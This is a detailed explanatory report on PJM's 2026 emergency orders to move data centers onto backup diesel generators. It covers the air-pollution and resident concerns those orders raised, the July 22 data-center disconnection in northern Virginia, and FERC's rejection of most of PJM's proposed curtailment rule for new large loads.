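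Loudoun County, which includes Ashburn, had 5,447 of the permitted generators in September 2025, with a combined capacity of more than 13.6 GW, the Chesapeake Bay Journal reported. That is more than the 9 GW Capstone had estimated from federal data in January, so the federal data probably missed many generators. Switching data centers to backup power would free less than 13.6 GW on the grid, because operators may not have installed every permitted generator, they usually buy spares, and a data center can relieve the grid only of the power it was drawing.

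Virginia limits when a generator can run based on how clean it is. Inside Climate News reported that Tier IV generators, and Tier II generators with added pollution controls, can run for extended periods outside emergencies. Tier II generators without those controls can run only in emergencies, for up to 500 hours. Running for nine hours on July 3 would use less than 2% of that allowance.

Operators also test the engines by running them for 15 or 30 minutes at a time. Virginia limits the hours when they can do this, partly to avoid adding to pollution from heavy commuter traffic, according to the Chesapeake Bay Journal. An Action at 5:32 p.m. on July 2 would have started far more engines, for much longer, during the evening rush hour.

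Data centers do not have to notify the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality when they use backup generators, even in a declared power emergency, so state regulators might not have known which ones were running. After Winter Storm Fern, a department spokesperson told Inside Climate News that it had no information on how many had run. John McAuliff, a state delegate from Loudoun County, had introduced a bill to require notice to the department and air monitoring nearby.

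Wright's order would have produced a better record in one respect, because it would have required PJM to give the Energy Department a list of generators. But that list was for federal officials, and it would not have covered demand response or ordinary outages, which were the reasons the engines ran in July.

#### How much pollution the permits allow

Damian Pitt, a professor at Virginia Commonwealth University, found that data-center generators ran for only 4% to 7% of the time their permits allowed. If they ran for all the permitted time, their emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides would greatly exceed those of any gas-fired power plant in the region. Even at current use, Pitt told Inside Climate News, some neighborhoods near clusters of data centers have at least as much exposure to emissions as neighborhoods near Dominion's Possum Point power station.

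A 2024 report for Virginia's General Assembly concluded that existing rules "largely curb adverse impacts", the Chesapeake Bay Journal reported. But it said that in a widespread outage, hundreds of generators could start in a small area and pollute the air across the region.

A Backup Generator Action could resemble that exception. To relieve an overloaded line into northern Virginia, PJM would choose the data centers with the greatest effect on the line, many of which are close together. That would concentrate the exhaust in the neighborhoods that already have the most generators. PJM's procedure takes no account of air quality or the distance to homes.

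### Residents' objections

Elena Schlossberg, who runs a group opposing data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, objected before the heat peaked. "Nothing says life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness like breathing in diesel fumes," she told Wittenberg and Storrow ahead of the July 4 holiday. After the smoke at ACC9, she complained to Business Insider about "normalizing" diesel as a way to protect the grid.

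Two weeks later, Greg Pirio, a resident of Sterling, Virginia, complained about a Vantage data center's backup generators, which ran for almost 24 hours on July 16 and 17 after a power failure. He recorded 60 decibels at his property line, above the county's nighttime limit of 55, and left home because of the noise and fumes, according to *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* (Williams, 2026). Smoke from Canadian wildfires had already made the air dangerous, so the generators were not the only cause of the pollution that day.

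PJM had nothing to do with this run either. On-site gas turbines normally power the data center, and those turbines, rather than the grid, may have failed. The case is still relevant to Wright's order because it shows that neighbors can do little once an operator has an emergency. Michael Rolband, DEQ's director, told Pirio that the department had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions" under current rules.

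Koran Saines, who represents Sterling on the Loudoun County Board of Supervisors, responded by proposing that county staff look for ways to regulate backup generators. Another supervisor, Michael Turner, had wanted to require cleaner Tier IV engines since at least 2025. These would reduce the harm when generators run for a long time, whether because of an outage or an instruction from PJM. However, they cost more, and developers can build elsewhere.

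Residents had stopped an earlier plan that Virginia regulators proposed in early 2023. It would have let data centers in northern Virginia use backup generators more continuously for five months because of expected transmission problems. Homeowners' associations fought the proposal, and the industry itself eventually asked the regulators to withdraw it. Residents had no similar chance to oppose PJM's request in June 2026, when Wright approved it within three days.

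### Whether a few hours of diesel is better than a blackout

PJM's Shields defended the use of the generators when the first order came out in January, calling them "a last resort specifically to avoid outages for residential customers".

Blackouts in the July heat could have been deadly, because households that lose power also lose air conditioning. Hille quoted a Baltimore meteorologist who called heat the leading killer among weather hazards. Diesel pollution is dangerous too. Cheyenne Falat, an emergency physician at the University of Maryland Medical Center, warned in the same article that more air pollution can have "disastrous effects", especially for people with chronic airway conditions. But the July 2 Warning lasted less than three hours, and running data centers on diesel for that long would probably have done less harm than cutting thousands of megawatts of power to ordinary customers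 in such heat. Many of the same diesel generators would also have started if blackouts had reached the data centers.

This argument does not settle who should bear the harm. The whole region would benefit from avoiding a blackout, but the people beside the data centers would breathe most of the exhaust. The argument is also weaker for engines that run every summer. Before Wright signed the June order, the Center for Progressive Reform feared that emergency runs would become normal because data centers were growing faster than the power supply. Maryland, for example, exempts backup generators from the fuller review required for power plants, partly because it expects them to run rarely. The center suggested that states with such exemptions reconsider them.

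The center overstated one point when it called June the third time in 2026 that backup generators in PJM's region would be "directed to run". The January and May orders had only allowed PJM to direct them, and PJM had not done so. The center's broader concern is reasonable, since even a rarely used emergency tool can become a substitute for building enough capacity.

Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, blamed data centers for the tight margin and argued that those that do not bring enough supply should be the ones to lose power. He expected PJM to get through the week unless it had a run of bad luck with power plants, but told Condon that data centers had put the region "in a place where luck matters". His group wanted more batteries to support data centers, so they could leave the grid without burning diesel.

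Mark Christie, a former member of FERC and Virginia's utility commission, also worried more about growth than about the order. He praised PJM for meeting "a tremendous challenge" but told Storrow that Dominion was trying to connect another 70 GW of data centers, and that the grid could not come close to meeting that demand in similar heat. Backup generators could run those data centers for an evening, but not for the rest of the year.

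Other grids have reduced their need for such measures. California has added many large batteries and has not had to ask customers to conserve during high demand for several years, the New York Times reported, while PJM has been slow to add batteries. Utilities are also considering whether data centers could adjust their power use when the grid is under strain, according to Axios' *The grid's climate stress test* (2026). The research institute EPRI has tested this with an AI data center in Arizona. Maryland, however, has scaled back its efforts to reduce household demand. Its legislature temporarily cut the state's main energy efficiency program by about a third in 2026 to lower bills, Condon reported.

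## July 8 to December 2026: the second order and PJM's plan for a permanent curtailment rule

PJM asked Wright for authority over backup generators again on July 13, six days after the extended June order expired. Wright granted it, but PJM again did not use it. By then PJM was also working on a permanent rule that would have taken many new data centers off grid power much earlier in a shortage. FERC, the federal energy regulator, rejected most of that rule on October 9.

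### The second July order

Frederick Bresler, PJM's chief operating officer, forecast a peak of about 162,700 MW for Wednesday, July 15, about 5,500 MW below the estimate of what the July 2 peak would have been without demand response. In the July 13 application, he wrote that PJM might miss its day-ahead reserve requirement and might have to call on demand response and cut its exports.

The application combined the requests for power plants and backup generators that PJM had made separately in June. Bresler dropped Bryson's 50 MW threshold and the request for permission to disconnect customers. PJM now asked only that utilities take "lawful actions" and help customers bring their backup equipment online, which was closer to what Wright had been willing to grant.

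Wright signed Order No. 202-26-35 the next day. According to the Department of Energy, it was in force from 11:59 p.m. on July 14 to 11:59 p.m. on July 21, a week rather than the original June order's three days. The trigger for using backup generators was the same as in June. PJM had already told utilities about its request in *Posting 105389* (2026) so that they could start talking to large customers, as Attachment O of its emergency manual requires.

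Demand on July 15 peaked at 159,021 MW between 5 and 6 p.m., about 3,700 MW below Bresler's forecast. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) attributed much of the difference that week to wildfire smoke from Minnesota and Canada, which drifted south across PJM's region from July 15 to 17. The smoke kept temperatures 2 to 7 degrees below the day-ahead forecasts, so people used less air conditioning. It also made solar output harder to predict.

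PJM did not go beyond EEA 1. It had served about 161,600 MW on July 1 without calling on demand response, so it could manage a lower peak two weeks later even with many plants out of service. Dajewski's preliminary outage figures for the period include 15,248 MW and 17,707 MW, both well above the seasonal average of 12,800 MW. PJM still had all its demand response available and was several steps away from a Backup Generator Warning.

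PJM did use the other half of the order, which covered 609 generating units at 58 power plants, with a combined capacity of about 25,300 MW. Of those units, 23 ran beyond their permit limits for a total of 692 hours. Dajewski counted the single, combined order among the week's successes but said it had been difficult to explain to plant owners when the order applied to them.

### Orders for other regions and later months

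Wright also issued backup generator orders for the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), whose grid runs from Montana to Louisiana. In late July, Hoplamazian counted six such authorizations since May for PJM and SPP together, including extensions. Four were for PJM, which leaves two for SPP. SPP had not used its authority either, and expected to return to normal operations if the weather improved that week.

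The Energy Department lists three more 2026 orders for PJM's region between the July 14 order and the end of October. As of October 15, PJM had still not used the authority.

Although PJM's demand peaks in summer, data centers help explain the orders in the fall. At a FERC conference on October 21, Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, said that data centers use almost the same amount of power all year, so demand no longer falls as far in the spring and fall maintenance seasons (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference*, 2026). PJM had already run into this problem in May.

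### The disconnection of July 22

The unplanned transfer in northern Virginia began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, about eight hours after Wright's order expired, when a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service. Protective equipment isolated the fault properly, and customers should barely have noticed, but data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to their own backup power, and another 1,099 MW followed.

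Data center operators set their equipment to disconnect from the grid quickly when it detects abnormal voltage, to protect their computers. The brief disturbance from the fault caused the first group to disconnect, and the resulting rise in voltage caused the second group to do the same. Disconnecting was sensible for each site, but the combined effect made the disturbance worse.

The grid's frequency rose too. Power plants were still producing for customers who had stopped drawing power from the grid, and surplus generation pushes the frequency above its normal 60 hertz. PJM's dispatchers quickly lowered the output of power plants and used equipment to lower the voltage. According to PJM, they brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow 30. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

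The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, more than the roughly 3,800 MW that Dominion's Starling gave. Demand across PJM's whole region fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3,779 MW, or 3.8%. PJM did not explain the difference. The regional figure also includes changes in other customers' demand, which normally rises at that time of the morning.

It was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. Earlier events in Dominion's territory, on July 10, 2024, and February 17, 2025, each involved about 1,500 MW. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, argued that the data centers' settings were too sensitive and said "they should not disconnect from the grid."

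#### How a planned transfer would differ

A Backup Generator Action could take as much demand off the grid as the July 22 fault did, but PJM would already be short of power, so the drop would close the shortfall instead of creating a surplus. If 3,800 MW left the grid evenly over the 15 minutes that PJM's procedure allows, demand would fall by about 250 MW a minute, and dispatchers could adjust power plants as demand fell.

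PJM would also choose where demand was cut. On July 22, which data centers dropped off the grid depended on the settings of each site's equipment. A similar accident at 5:30 p.m. on July 2 might have eased the shortage, but dispatchers could not have relied on it, and the voltage swings could have caused new problems on lines already at their limits.

The incident was a poor test of PJM's emergency procedure because the transfer was automatic, so nobody had to telephone a site manager or find out which sites were exempt.

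Mandatory rules may eventually make accidental transfers rarer. On July 16, six days before the disconnection, FERC ordered NERC to write reliability standards for data centers and similar loads, which its standards did not yet cover. The first set is due by December 31, 2026, but ride-through requirements, which would make these loads stay connected through brief disturbances, will probably not follow until 2027. PJM is considering its own requirements for new connections. It faced the same problem with wind and solar farms, whose equipment also disconnected during minor faults, and adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

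### PJM's case for a permanent rule

The Energy Secretary must agree to each emergency order, and the orders add no supply. Zhao, the Dartmouth researcher, told Hoplamazian that running data centers on their own generators in heat waves was not a long-term solution. PJM's board took a similar view of the larger shortage, writing in a July 27 letter that "this reliability threat requires decisive action", as Jaffe (2026) reported in *Facing economic, capacity, and regulatory pressures, PJM offers new policies*.

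The immediate reason was PJM's latest capacity auction, in which it buys capacity for a future year. The July auction, for the year starting in June 2028, secured 138,318 MW. That was 6,831 MW less than PJM needed to meet its reliability requirement, even though the price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day. The previous auction had also fallen short, by 6,623 MW.

PJM's members had spent months discussing what to do. Only one of their proposals won a supermajority, a plan for an extra purchase of capacity, and the board thought it would not reliably fill the gap, according to National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026). The board decided on four measures of its own:

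- a mandatory registry of large loads
- a one-time purchase of additional capacity, called the Reliability Backstop Procurement
- early curtailment of new large loads that had not brought enough supply, called the Interim Resource Adequacy Service
- payment for large loads that cut back under the curtailment rule

PJM filed the backstop purchase with FERC on July 31 and the other three measures on August 13.

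### Who would have had to cut back

The curtailment rule would have applied to new large loads that started taking power after June 1, 2027. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* gives the fullest account of the filing. PJM set the threshold at a combined peak of 50 MW at one electrical site, and in some configurations would have added together the loads of related facilities within a mile of each other. The August definition could have covered three 20 MW buildings with separate grid connections, which fell below the threshold under Bryson's June definition.

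Only the part of a site's demand not matched by new supply would have been subject to curtailment. For example, a 300 MW data center that had brought 200 MW of new capacity could have been told to cut 100 MW. PJM called this Bring Your Own New Capacity. A data center could have contracted with several power plants, and one plant could have supported several data centers, as long as nobody counted the same megawatt twice. The owner of the new supply generally had to offer it in PJM's capacity auctions for ten years in a row and accept whatever price the auction set.

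When power ran short, PJM would have divided the necessary cut among utility areas according to how much uncovered new load each had, the American Public Power Association reported:

area's cut = total cut × (area's uncovered new load ÷ region's uncovered new load)

If PJM had needed 600 MW, and one area had 900 MW of uncovered load and another 300 MW, the first would have had to cut 450 MW and the second 150 MW. Utilities and states would have decided which data centers to curtail.

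### How the rule differed from a federal order

The biggest difference was when PJM could curtail the new data centers. PJM would first have used its available power plants, called on customers who cut back voluntarily when prices are high, and canceled lower-priority exports. It could then have curtailed the data centers, before calling on pre-emergency demand response. Pilong told FERC that this gave PJM a step it could take "prior to impacting existing customers".

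A chart in PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) places this curtailment at EEA 1 and keeps the emergency use of backup generators at EEA 3. PJM would therefore have had two ways to take data centers off the grid, with most of its emergency steps between them.

| | Federal emergency order | PJM's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Energy Secretary, under section 202(c) | PJM's tariff, with FERC's approval |
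| How long it lasts | Usually a few days | From June 2027, until the site has enough new supply |
| Data centers covered | Existing and new sites with backup power | New sites, for the demand they have not covered |
| When PJM could use it | Just before or during EEA 3 | At EEA 1, before paid demand response |
| How a site complies | Runs its backup equipment | Switches to backup power or uses less |
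| Pollution limits | Waived as far as compliance requires | Still apply |
| Payment | None in PJM's procedure | Up to half of PJM's standard penalty rate |

PJM would have used the new rule far more readily than the federal order in weather like that of early July 2026, when it called pre-emergency demand response across its region on both July 2 and July 3. If the same conditions returned in 2028, new data centers without their own supply could expect to leave the grid before those calls, perhaps around midday, and stay off until the evening.

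The early start would have caused a problem for sites with ordinary diesel generators. Some permits let engines run only once PJM has declared EEA 2, and a change to PJM's tariff cannot waive pollution law. At EEA 1, a data center with such a permit would have needed batteries or cleaner generators, or else had to slow down or switch off some of its computers. PJM's emergency procedure for backup generators does not require data centers to reduce computing.

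The rule also would not have applied to data centers already on PJM's grid in July 2026, so PJM would still have needed Wright's order on July 2. The rule was meant to stop new data centers from making such days more common.

#### The effect on prices

PJM also wanted to stop buying capacity for uncovered new data centers, starting with the auction for 2029/2030, by leaving their demand out of the calculation of how much to buy. That would have spared households and other customers the higher prices caused by data centers that had brought no supply. In return, those data centers would have had a weaker claim to power on the hottest days, whether or not PJM curtailed them in a given year.

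### What the affected groups wanted

A data center developer would have had three choices, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*: bring new capacity, have the backstop purchase cover its needs, or accept possible curtailment. The third choice appealed to companies in a hurry, because a data center usually takes less time to build than a power plant. PJM's independent market monitor, Joe Bowring, had favored a stricter approach that would let PJM refuse service to large loads it could not supply reliably. On March 23, FERC rejected his complaint seeking that authority for PJM, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).

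In March, seven large AI and cloud companies had signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they needed and to pay for it. PJM presented its rule as a way of carrying out the pledge. But a company could support paying for power plants and still oppose losing grid power before other customers do.

Google gave an example of how a company might bring supply when it agreed on October 6 to buy 890 MW of new nuclear output from Constellation for 20 years. Constellation will get the output by upgrading 11 existing reactors. Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investor newsletter, reported that the first upgrade should be ready by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032, so even a company with plenty of money may wait years for the supply it has bought.

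Utilities were mainly concerned about who would pay. Scott Corwin, who heads the American Public Power Association, said other customers "should not bear the brunt" of the cost of serving data centers. Under the backstop plan, PJM would have charged utilities and other retail suppliers, and states would have decided how to divide the bill among customers. A utility that planned for a data center that never opened could have been left with the cost.

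States had a large stake in the details because PJM had left them the most contentious decisions, which were whom to cut and how to fund the payments. In an August 10 reply to a group of state legislators, PJM (2026) promised to adjust the size of the backstop purchase to account for state programs. The states also had broader complaints about PJM. In July 2025, nine governors had blamed its slowness in connecting new power plants for lost jobs and investment. To them, curtailing data centers might look like rationing a shortage that PJM had helped cause.

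Maryland's consumer advocate, David Lapp, wanted to keep households from paying for demand that might never appear. He asked PJM to confirm that it could still adjust its figures for the December capacity auction if it received new information about large loads, according to the reply from PJM's chief executive, Mills (2026). The request makes sense because PJM buys capacity based on forecasts, and a developer can cancel a data center long after its utility has included it in a forecast.

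The Energy Department took a similar position in October, when it urged PJM to make large new customers pay for the generation and infrastructure that serve them (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the department also made a rare filing at FERC. The department wanted PJM to track whether each project opened, shrank, fell behind schedule or disappeared, so that the costs would go to the customers responsible for them.

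### FERC's decisions

FERC ruled on the backstop purchase first. Gayed reported that on September 29 it accepted the basic design, including an average price cap of $555 per megawatt per day, but suspended the plan until February 28, 2027, while it considers who should pay. PJM had planned to start taking offers on September 30 and had to postpone. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

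On October 9, FERC rejected the curtailment rule and the provisions on bringing new capacity. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

The states' authority was at issue because states regulate retail service and most data centers are retail customers, which buy power for their own use. In a passage Gayed quoted, FERC objected that PJM's rule would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed".

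PJM had tried to avoid this objection by proposing to send its instructions to utilities, not data centers, and to let utilities and states choose the sites. FERC's reading still seems fair, because PJM's own description of the rule said that certain new large loads would lose power before other customers. A state that preferred to spread the cuts more widely would have been working against the rule.

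Two identical 100 MW data centers that brought no supply illustrate the discrimination concern. If one opened in May 2027 and the other in July, only the second would have had to cut back first, even though both would put the same strain on the grid on a hot evening. PJM could answer that it had already planned for the older site's demand.

FERC's decision did not affect Wright's emergency orders, which rest on a different section of the Federal Power Act. Because of the ruling, PJM still needs those orders to move data centers off the grid across its whole region.

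#### What FERC let PJM keep

FERC accepted the registry and the 50 MW definition of a large load, both effective October 12. As PJM proposed it, the registry covers new and existing sites and records each one's location, peak demand, planned growth and backup generation. State regulators and utilities can see the details, subject to confidentiality rules, and PJM plans to publish totals.

The registry could make the next emergency order much easier to use. In July PJM depended on totals that utilities collected shortly before a shortage. Once utilities supply the data, dispatchers should know better how much load could move in each area. They would still have to find out on the day whether the engines were available and how quickly each site could switch.

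### Where the plan stood in early December

The rejection left curtailment largely to the states, according to *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. A state could require its utilities to cut power to new data centers first, but differing state rules could encourage developers to build where they were least likely to lose power. PJM could also submit a revised plan to FERC.

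The planned backstop purchase shrank in the meantime. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might buy as little as 630 MW, less than a tenth of the original 6,831 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The revision supports Lapp's worry about paying for data centers that exist only in forecasts. The July heat wave is still just as serious, because the demand that strained the grid then came from customers already using power.

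On November 16, PJM and other grid operators filed broader proposals for connecting large loads. FERC had ordered them in June to justify their existing rules or propose changes, according to the law firm White & Case. PJM proposed to study requests from new data centers and new power plants together in a one-year review, Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A joint review could show earlier where new demand would exceed supply, but it would not by itself determine which customers PJM should cut off in a shortage.

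PJM had scheduled its next capacity auction, covering 2029/2030, for December. Because FERC had rejected the plan to leave uncovered data centers out of the calculation, their forecast demand would still count toward the capacity PJM tried to buy for everyone.
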